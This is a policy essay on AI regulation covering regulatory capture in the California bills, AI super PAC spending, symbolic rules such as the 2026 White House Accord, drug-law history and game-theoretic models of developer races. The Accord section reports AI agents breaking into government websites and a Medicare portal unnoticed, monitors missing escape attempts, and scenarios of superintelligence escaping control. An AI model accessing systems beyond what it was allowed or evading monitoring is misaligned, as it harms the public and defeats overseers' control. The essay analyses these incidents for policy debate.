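In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering to support SB 1047 if he amended it. Among other things, the company wanted the state to focus on punishing developers after a disaster rather than judging their safety practices beforehand. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions in August, and Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

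| What the bills contained | What happened to it | Who had wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the Attorney General to seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm | Wiener limited it in August 2024 to cases of actual harm or imminent danger | Anthropic |
| A new state agency for frontier models | Wiener dropped it in August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Criminal liability for lying to the state about safety | Wiener replaced it with civil penalties in August 2024 | Critics in the industry, who warned that developers could go to prison |
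| A ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a duty to be able to shut models down | Both fell with Newsom's veto, and Wiener left them out of SB 53 | Opponents of the whole bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| Yearly independent audits | They fell with the veto, and legislators removed them again from a draft of SB 53 | Not clear from the public record |
| Fines of up to $10 million in a draft of SB 53 | Legislators cut the maximum to $1 million | Not clear from the public record |

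The last two rows are vague because California makes companies disclose which bills they lobbied on but not which amendments they asked for. OpenAI made one request publicly, in an August 2025 letter to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European rules. SB 53 as signed lets developers follow a suitable federal rule on incident reporting, a much narrower provision than OpenAI wanted.

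These changes all made life easier for large companies without making it harder for small ones. Anthropic, the developer friendliest to the bill, had asked for some of them. It had an argument that did not depend on its profits, which was that officials did not yet know enough to judge safety practices in advance. That may have been true in 2024, but SB 53 included nothing like SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, the part of the earlier bill that came closest to a licence.

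### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and excluded anyone working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

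| Channel of influence | Interviews in which experts called it important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering officials toward some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social or technical prestige of company leaders | 7 |
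| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them thought this was not happening. Most also thought nobody had captured American AI policy yet. But there was hardly any American AI policy to capture in early 2024, and 17 interviews show what some well-placed people believed, not how often companies got the policies they wanted.

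Agenda-setting is effective partly because officials depend on the industry for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI. A legislator who wants to know whether a model can be shut down reliably may have to ask the company that built it.

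Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for regulatory capture in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The study is less informative than these figures suggest. Its list of 27 mechanisms includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, which need not involve shaping a rule. Two researchers labelled each article, and before discussing their disagreements they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Birhane, Angius and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

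### The accusation against the safety-minded companies

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's theory against the companies that were warning about AI. He wrote that some campaigners were true believers, but that the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competition.

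In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported an exemption from SB 53 for businesses with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had given a similar answer in 2023, when he wrote that regulators should leave small companies and open-source models alone and focus on the most capable systems.

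Amodei answers the charge that SB 53 crushes start-ups well, but his reply does not show that Anthropic has nothing to gain. The company advertises itself as careful, and it would benefit from a law that made its large rivals spend as much on safety as it does.

The accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that would have to follow the rules, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues list two statements by Andreessen and his firm among accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's own interests. Having such interests does not make the accusations, or Anthropic's warnings, false.

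Support for rules that would burden a company is better evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. OpenAI and Anthropic have also backed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, the bill for a register of AI auditors. Neither bill would burden them much, though the licence-like proposals both companies made in November would be far more demanding if Congress enacted them.

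Even costly rules can benefit the companies that follow them. If a law stopped all new frontier training tomorrow, OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling the models they had already trained, and no new company could catch up. Stigler thought every powerful industry would seek this kind of protection from newcomers. But the leading companies would also lose the enormous profits they hope to make from better models, so it is hard to say whether they would benefit overall.

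### Where the money went

Companies and their investors also spend directly on politics. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These disclosures are poor evidence of what the money was for, because Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI and the disclosures omit whether a company wanted stronger or weaker rules.

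Spending on elections is easier to interpret. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network's biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. The network wants faster AI development and a single national framework in place of differing state laws.

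The other side also gets money from the AI industry. Anthropic backs Public First, a network that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count of both sides' spending in the 2026 midterms, based on federal filings up to 20 October.

| Side | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | about $26 million | about $8 million |
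| Groups that want stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

CNBC put the total at about $78.5 million, so these figures leave out some spending. They still show the two sides spending similar amounts, with the safety side slightly ahead.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary by 35% to 39%. More AI money was spent for him than against him, and we do not know how the vote would have gone without any, so his loss does not show that the industry punished him for his bill.

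Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes to a backlash in both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Two committees had spent $4.8 million on the losing Senate candidate in South Carolina. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but it was not neutral, and several Republicans it supported also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

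The losses may understate the network's influence, because the threat of spending can be enough to deter legislators. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash late in the campaign, and it plans to spend again in 2028. A state legislator deciding whether to write a bill like Bores's might think about that money even if she never sees an advertisement. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, says intimidation was the aim. But Public First's network gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's run for Congress, so a legislator who writes a safety bill may now expect support as well as opposition.

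The public filings are also incomplete. Sledge found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. The network's nonprofit arm can run issue ads without naming its donors. HR NEWS says the safety side also has transparency problems.

The evidence for the kind of capture Andreessen describes is weak, since the American laws mostly spare small companies. There is stronger evidence that companies have weakened or blocked rules, and the California bills are the best example. Some of the AI industry's money supports regulation, but the industry has mostly gotten lawmakers to drop duties proposed in earlier drafts.

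*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep rivals out, but that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and teachers. Such a regulator might spend so much time on questions like whether a chatbot may give legal advice that it has little left to assess whether anyone can control the next model.

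### Whether governments can be trusted with it

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok would not expect governments to regulate AI well even if companies had no influence over the rules. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) argues that politicians have little reason to care about existential risk, because most of its costs fall on foreigners and on people who will live after the next election. He compares this risk with public debt and climate change, whose costs governments have often passed on to later generations.

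He also thinks that governments will race to build dangerous AI themselves. They regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, but they built thousands of nuclear weapons. If they treated AI the same way, the public would lose many of its benefits and still face most of the danger.

Tabarrok thinks even a successful campaign for safety might backfire. American environmentalists won a law in 1970 that made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects. He says the law now delays solar and wind farms, while oil and gas projects enjoy exemptions. He sees early signs of the same thing in AI. When Altman testified before the Senate in 2023, one senator quoted his warning about a threat to humanity's existence and suggested he might have meant the effect on jobs.

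Some evidence supports his worry about military competition. The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military purposes, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* reports that 20 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of AI in September 2026, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign.

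Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong, but support it because they think the world is in even more danger without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusts this kind of reasoning because people who think everything is doomed anyway may take reckless gambles. Kokotajlo answered that people accept risky surgery when a patient will probably die without it. That comparison is fair if unregulated AI would probably be disastrous, so the two disagree mostly about how dangerous it would be.

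A commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone who distrusts governments for being short-sighted would trust companies instead. Tabarrok replied that companies plan further ahead than politicians because the price of an asset depends on its future. For example, a farmer about to retire will not ruin his soil, since that would lower the price of the farm.

A farmer who ruins his own soil loses money, but an AI company would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion might consider a training run that would add $50 billion to its value but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the shareholders count only their money, the risk of extinction costs them about $10 billion on average, so the run looks like a good investment. The share price leaves out the value of eight billion people's lives. Tabarrok admits that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important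 ways, and says the question is whether governments can improve them.

Governments' incentives may also be a little better than he suggests. Extinction would kill a country's own voters, and a 1% chance of it amounts to more than three million expected deaths in the United States. That should alarm even a government that cares only about its own citizens. If the danger could arrive within a few years, as some of the developers' own staff believe, even short-sighted politicians have reason to care about it.

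Tabarrok's military argument is harder to answer, but it counts mainly against rules that exempt the state, not in favour of leaving companies alone. As another commenter pointed out, governments can build dangerous AI whether or not they regulate anyone else. An army could also buy an unregulated company's models or seize them.

Kokotajlo favours rules that leave little room for bargaining. At a minimum, he would make developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that no company could build AGI in secret. He worries that a more complicated system of tests and safeguards would end up exempting the large companies that most need to stop. He thinks companies would find it harder to capture a pause that applied to everyone, but he doubts that governments would impose one on such powerful companies.

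David Krueger, a researcher who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, wants international limits on what AI systems can do, and suggests that the surest way to stop the AI race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. In an interview with Krueger, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila objects that heavy regulation usually concentrates power in the companies with the best political connections. This is a good objection to a licensing system that officials can apply selectively, but it is less convincing against an end to chip production, because even the best-connected AI company needs new chips.

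### Judging a rule apart from its supporters

Regulation could reduce the risk even if Andreessen is right about everyone's motives and every chief executive who asks for it secretly wants to crush the competition. The opinion article in The Indian Express argues that the case for regulating AI does not depend on these motives. For example, a law requiring developers to test dangerous models on computers with no internet connection would be equally effective at containing the models whatever its supporters' motives were.

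A supporter's interests can still be a useful clue, because some supporters profit only if the rule fails. The bootleggers made money from Sunday closing because people kept drinking. A company that made catalytic converters also had a selfish reason to support the Clean Air Act, but it gained because carmakers fitted the converters, which was the law's purpose.

When an AI company supports a rule, it helps to ask whether the company would gain more if the rule worked or if it failed. If Anthropic hopes a law will force its rivals to contain their models as carefully as it says it contains its own, Anthropic gains only if the law makes them do so. A developer that supports a weak federal law to escape a stricter state one gains because the federal law demands less. In both cases, one can judge whether the law reduces the danger by reading what it requires and checking whether anyone enforces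 it.

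## Rules that reassure the public without lowering the risk

With symbolic regulation, the public hears that a problem has been dealt with, while the companies involved carry on much as before. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because a senator may sincerely believe in a weak bill and a company may think it was already doing enough.

### Why people accept reassurance

Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, gave the classic account in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He wanted to know why laws that the public had demanded, such as the antitrust laws, often did so little to the industries they targeted. He argued that a regulatory law has two audiences. Organised groups such as railways want something tangible, perhaps a higher rate or an exemption, and they stay involved while officials work out the details. Most other people never see those details and want to know that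 someone is in charge. A strict-sounding law can satisfy them even if the agency enforcing it has hardly any staff. Edelman called the result "quiescence", meaning that people stop asking for protection because they think they have it.

George Stigler thought voters tolerate bad regulation because each loses too little to bother opposing it. In Edelman's account, voters might lose a great deal without noticing.

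The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised a similar idea in *Beyond Fear* (2003), "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. One of his examples was the soldiers with unloaded guns who guarded American airports after the attacks of September 2001. Yampolskiy borrowed the phrase to describe limits on the size of AI models.

Schneier later defended some security theater. Strangers almost never steal babies from hospitals, but parents worry about it, so a cheap electronic tag on the baby's ankle brings their feelings closer to the facts. This argument applies when people are more frightened than they should be. If Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger from AI is even roughly right, most people are probably not frightened enough, and reassurance would move them further from the facts.

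### Four tests of a symbolic rule

A rule is likely to be symbolic if:

- companies were already doing what it demands;
- nobody outside the company can check whether it complies;
- nothing happens to a company that breaks it;
- no decision would have gone differently without it.

The last test matters most, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing what would have happened without the rule. The other tests help answer that question, but a rule can fail one of them and still be useful. For example, a law that requires what every company already does will change nothing this year, but it might stop a company from dropping the practice next year when money is short.

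### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord concerns the AI that companies are building now. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the order defines the new term exactly as the law already defined the old one and does not mention risk.

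The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of protection:

1. "Robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
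2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

These are sensible precautions. The Accord is voluntary, but the government offered it as a substitute for regulation. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of alarming safety failures.

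Much of the Accord was not new. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators access earlier in September, and OpenAI had put a board committee in charge of safety in 2024. The Accord may mean more change for the other signatories, and any of the six could find it a little more embarrassing to retreat now that all of them are on record.

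Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was keeping its promises, because under the Accord the auditor reports to the company's own board and no public authority receives the reports. A good auditor can find things that a company misses. According to Görgen, researchers at Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without OpenAI noticing. But if an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed one escape attempt in four, the directors would hear about it, while the government and the public would not unless the company chose to tell them. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September.

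The auditor would also have little to measure the company against. The Accord does not set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, points out that the text leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they would write their own. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that they can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

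A company that broke its promise would face no set penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" without specifying any. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that the government gained no new power to fine a company or block a model, which leaves only political and reputational pressure. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for deceiving the public with a false promise, but it would be hard to prove in court that the company's controls were not "robust".

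The Accord is mostly symbolic, though it could have some value if a company took it seriously. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, so the Accord did not cause that decision. The attack on Hugging Face in July is a better test of whether the Accord would change what companies do. Görgen, citing The New York Times, writes that OpenAI employees had warned managers months earlier that nobody was monitoring the new models adequately during tests. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Under the Accord, an internal team with real authority might have taken the same warning to the board, and directors might have delayed the tests. But the directors could also have agreed with the managers, and nobody outside the company would have known there had been a choice.

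The signatories were open about wanting to reassure people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology. People should have more confidence if the controls work, but he asked for that confidence before anyone had checked whether they do.

The same lunch also fits Edelman's theory rather well. Many Americans are organising against data centres in their own towns, and a Marist poll cited by MercoPress found that 65% of registered voters opposed building them in their area. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Trump said the executives had agreed to respond to this opposition with more money for local schools or steps to reduce energy costs. The much larger public that worries about safety received a one-page pledge rather than the kind of tangible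 offer made to the organised opponents.

### What happened to the last set of promises

President Biden had announced a similar agreement in July 2023. Seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to test their products for security risks and to help people recognise AI-generated material. The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) reported that, according to experts, the companies already did these things, and that no regulator would enforce the promises. More companies joined later.

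Two years later, Wang and colleagues graded 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies had disclosed publicly. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well and kept its security measures private, which would be reasonable. But because outsiders cannot check the promise, they cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. The wide range of scores suggests that some companies took the commitments more seriously than others, and the Accord has no mechanism for bringing the worst ones up to the level of the best.

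### What the public wants

If symbolic rules are meant to calm the public, it matters what the public is asking for. The established American pollsters Gallup and the Pew Research Center have asked about regulation in general, while the campaign groups ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute have paid for polls about stopping AI systems more capable than people.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
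|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024, published April 2025 | 5,410 US adults | Whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Whether developers should have to prove that systems are safe before release, and whether to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 87% for proof, 60% for a ban |
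| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How developers should proceed with superhuman AI | 64% wanted no development until it is provably safe and controllable, or none ever |

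The campaigners' figures call for some caution because the 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proved safe. Waiting for proof is also hard to disagree with when the pollster doesn't mention the drawbacks. Gallup's question is more informative because it made people choose between safety and speed, though some may have chosen safety because the question mentioned "data security" and they were worried about their bank details, not superintelligence.

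Majorities this large are still unlikely to come from wording alone. But people can favour a law without caring much about it. If most of the 80% choose a candidate on the cost of living, a legislator may lose few votes by ignoring their view or by passing a law that is only symbolic.

Most Americans also doubt the regulators. In the same Pew survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Pew ran the survey a year after Biden's agreement, so even if the agreement reassured some people, it did not leave most of them satisfied.

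Nobody seems to have run a good experiment on whether announcing a law makes people trust advanced AI more. The nearest evidence comes from *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), which surveyed 302 people about various uses of AI. A label certifying that auditors had approved a system raised participants' trust in it and their willingness to use it, particularly when the stakes were high. But the products were imaginary, and participants could not tell whether the audit behind the label was any good. If the effect carries over to laws, a weak law might reassure people nearly as well as a strong one. This is plausible, but the survey is thin evidence for it.

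### Are weak rules better than none?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warns that "weak regulation that serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior" can be as harmful as no regulation. It particularly worries about a federal law that would require basic disclosure and stop states from requiring more. It prefers outright bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before and throughout a system's use, limits on data collection, and strong antitrust enforcement.

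One argument against weak laws is that they can displace stronger ones. If Congress required only a yearly transparency statement and overrode state laws, Illinois would lose its independent audits before they began in 2028. Anyone can check for this danger by reading the bill.

The other argument is that a weak law makes people think the problem is under control, so they stop pushing for more. Edelman called this quiescence, and it is much harder to prove. The reaction of David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, at least shows how it might happen. Basu writes that Sacks treated the Accord as if the work were done, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start".

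Supporters of modest rules answer that a government has to start somewhere. Officials who receive incident reports learn what goes wrong, and an agency with trained inspectors can take on harder work later. A law that sets up such an agency may be worth having even if its first rules are weak. The Accord could conceivably lead to legislation too. Crowell & Moring points out that the Frontier Act, the bill introduced in the House, includes many of the same principles. In October California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, and Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

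It is unclear whether small steps lead to larger ones. Psychologists have studied a version of this, the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a large one. When Beaman and colleagues pooled the experiments in 1983, the average effect was small, and in many of the studies it was absent or reversed. The experiments also studied individuals rather than legislatures. History is probably a better guide, and American drug law is a good case because Congress began with a weak rule and ended with one of the strictest licensing systems in the world.

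### American drug law in 1906, 1938 and 1962

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was mainly a labelling law. It banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines and made manufacturers declare certain dangerous ingredients, such as opium and cocaine. Manufacturers did not have to show that a medicine was safe or that it worked. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels did not cover false claims to cure a disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but only when the government could prove fraud.

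Many manufacturers then printed "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" on their bottles, which AI Now could cite as support. The guarantee came from the manufacturer, but buyers easily mistook it for the government's approval. The weak law therefore helped to sell worthless medicines for some years, until officials abolished the wording because it misled buyers.

By 1933 the FDA wanted a stronger law, and its supporters in Congress introduced a bill that stalled for five years. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had tested the liquid's flavour but not its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

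Selling an untested medicine was legal. The FDA could seize this one only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Inspectors tracked down almost all the remaining stock. Within a year, Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

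In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. While she held it up, doctors abroad worked out that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide. The drug wasn't on sale in the United States, but the company had given samples to doctors as part of a supposed trial, and the official American count was 17. The scandal rescued a drug reform bill that was in trouble in the Senate, and from 1962 a company needed the FDA's explicit approval and had to prove that its drug worked.

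This history gives each side of the dispute some support. The 1906 law made quack remedies look respectable, as AI Now would expect, but it also gave the country the inspectors who recovered the elixir, and without them many more people would have died. Kelsey's case is stronger evidence for building up regulation gradually, since the 1938 law prevented most of a disaster even though Congress had left a large gap in it.

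But Congress strengthened each weak law only after a scandal over drugs that had killed or maimed people, 32 years after the first law and 24 years after the second. Without a disaster, it can wait much longer. The 1938 law also covered cosmetics, but only lightly, and Congress did not substantially strengthen those rules until 2022.

### Whether there would be time for a second law

Drug law could develop this way because nearly all Americans survived the drug disasters and could demand a better law. If a superintelligence permanently escaped human control, there might be no legislature left to pass one.

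A less capable system might cause a smaller disaster first. If it killed several hundred people, Congress might act as quickly as it did in 1938, and the trained inspectors and good records that weak rules had already produced would then be valuable. That depends on an accident serious enough to shock legislators but still survivable, which nobody can promise. So far the failures of 2026 have killed no one, and the federal government's main response was the Accord.

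Americans also got their 1962 drug law largely because of a tragedy in other countries. Thalidomide could not spread on its own, so a country that refused the drug was mostly safe from it. A superintelligence that escaped in one country could reach the rest over the internet, and a careful country might get no more warning than the one that built it.

Legislators could depend less on a disaster to prompt stricter rules by writing those rules into the first law. The law could initially require only reports from developers, then require them to get permission for further training as soon as any model evaded its developer's controls, even if nobody got hurt. Officials would not have to win a new vote during a crisis, when they might have days rather than the eight months or so that Congress took to respond to the elixir. Companies would lobby against this trigger. They would also have a strong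 reason to overlook a model that set it off, so the law would need inspectors who could check for themselves.

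## How a binding rule changes a race between developers

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and many of their employees have said that AI development should go more slowly, yet their companies keep building. They may not mean it, or each company may fear that a less careful rival would overtake it, so that even a developer who takes the danger seriously takes too little care. In that case a binding rule could make everyone safer even if it contained no technical knowledge, because developers could be careful without losing the race. Mathematical models of such races help to work out when a rule would do this and when it would achieve nothing.

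### Two developers

Suppose two companies are racing to build a superintelligence, and each can be careful or fast. A company gets 100 if it wins and there is no disaster, and 0 otherwise. The risk of disaster is 5% if a careful company wins and 20% if a fast one does. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. These invented numbers give each company the following average payoffs.

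| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| The company is fast | 64 | 40 |

The 64, for instance, is 100 multiplied by an 80% chance of winning and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. A company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. So both are fast and get 40 each, with a 20% risk of disaster. If both had been careful, they would have got 47.5 each, and the risk would have been 5%.

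A law can change the companies' choices by punishing fast development. Being fast gains a company 16.5 if its rival is careful and 21 if its rival is fast, so an expected penalty above 21 makes being careful the better choice in either case. Both companies are then careful, neither is penalized, and each is 7.5 better off than without the law. Companies can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that restricts them.

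The effect of a penalty between 16.5 and 21 is less certain because it depends on what each company expects its rival to do. A company will be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but will still race if it expects its rival to be fast.

The law helps only to the extent that careful development reduces risk. If the careful developer's risk were also 20%, two careful companies would get 40 each, the same as two fast ones, and the world would face the same 20% risk. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, a rule that makes every developer careful will not save anyone, though a rule that stops them from building one still could.

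### If disaster is worse than losing

In the example, a company considers a disaster no worse than losing to a competitor. That assumption is strange if the disaster would kill the company's own staff. If a disaster counts as −200 instead of 0, the payoffs change as follows.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 37.5 | −15 |
| The company is fast | 30 | 0 |

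Even without a penalty, a company now prefers to be careful if its rival is careful. But it still prefers to be fast if its rival is fast. Being careful would then cut the total risk only from 20% to 17%, because the fast rival would probably win anyway, and the company would give up most of its own chance of winning. With these numbers, a company facing a fast rival would choose to be careful only if it rated disaster as worse than −700.

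A company can be terrified of a disaster and still race. It needs a good reason to believe that its rivals will be careful, and a law with inspectors can provide one even if the penalties are modest.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, allow for any number of teams and let each team choose how careful to be. Their model has five variables:

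- *n* is the number of teams;
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*;
- *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners;
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety);
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

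Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The easiest case to solve is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, every team chooses total safety.

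With five teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The table gives the risks for the other cases, also with *μ* = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because each team has less chance of winning on capability and so less to lose by taking big risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

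Enmity always raises the risk. A team that would be fairly content to see a rival succeed has less reason to gamble.

In the model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak may take risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind may drop precautions to stay ahead. But when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

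Suppose the law requires all five teams in the first example to keep a safety level of at least 0.9. They would all prefer a lower level, so they all choose exactly 0.9, and the risk falls from 60% to 10%. Each team still has a one in five chance of winning, because they have all slowed down by the same amount.

The law works so well in the model partly because teams there can choose any level of safety. Nobody knows how to reach a safety level of 0.9 for superintelligence, so the law would amount to a ban.

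### When regulating a race does harm

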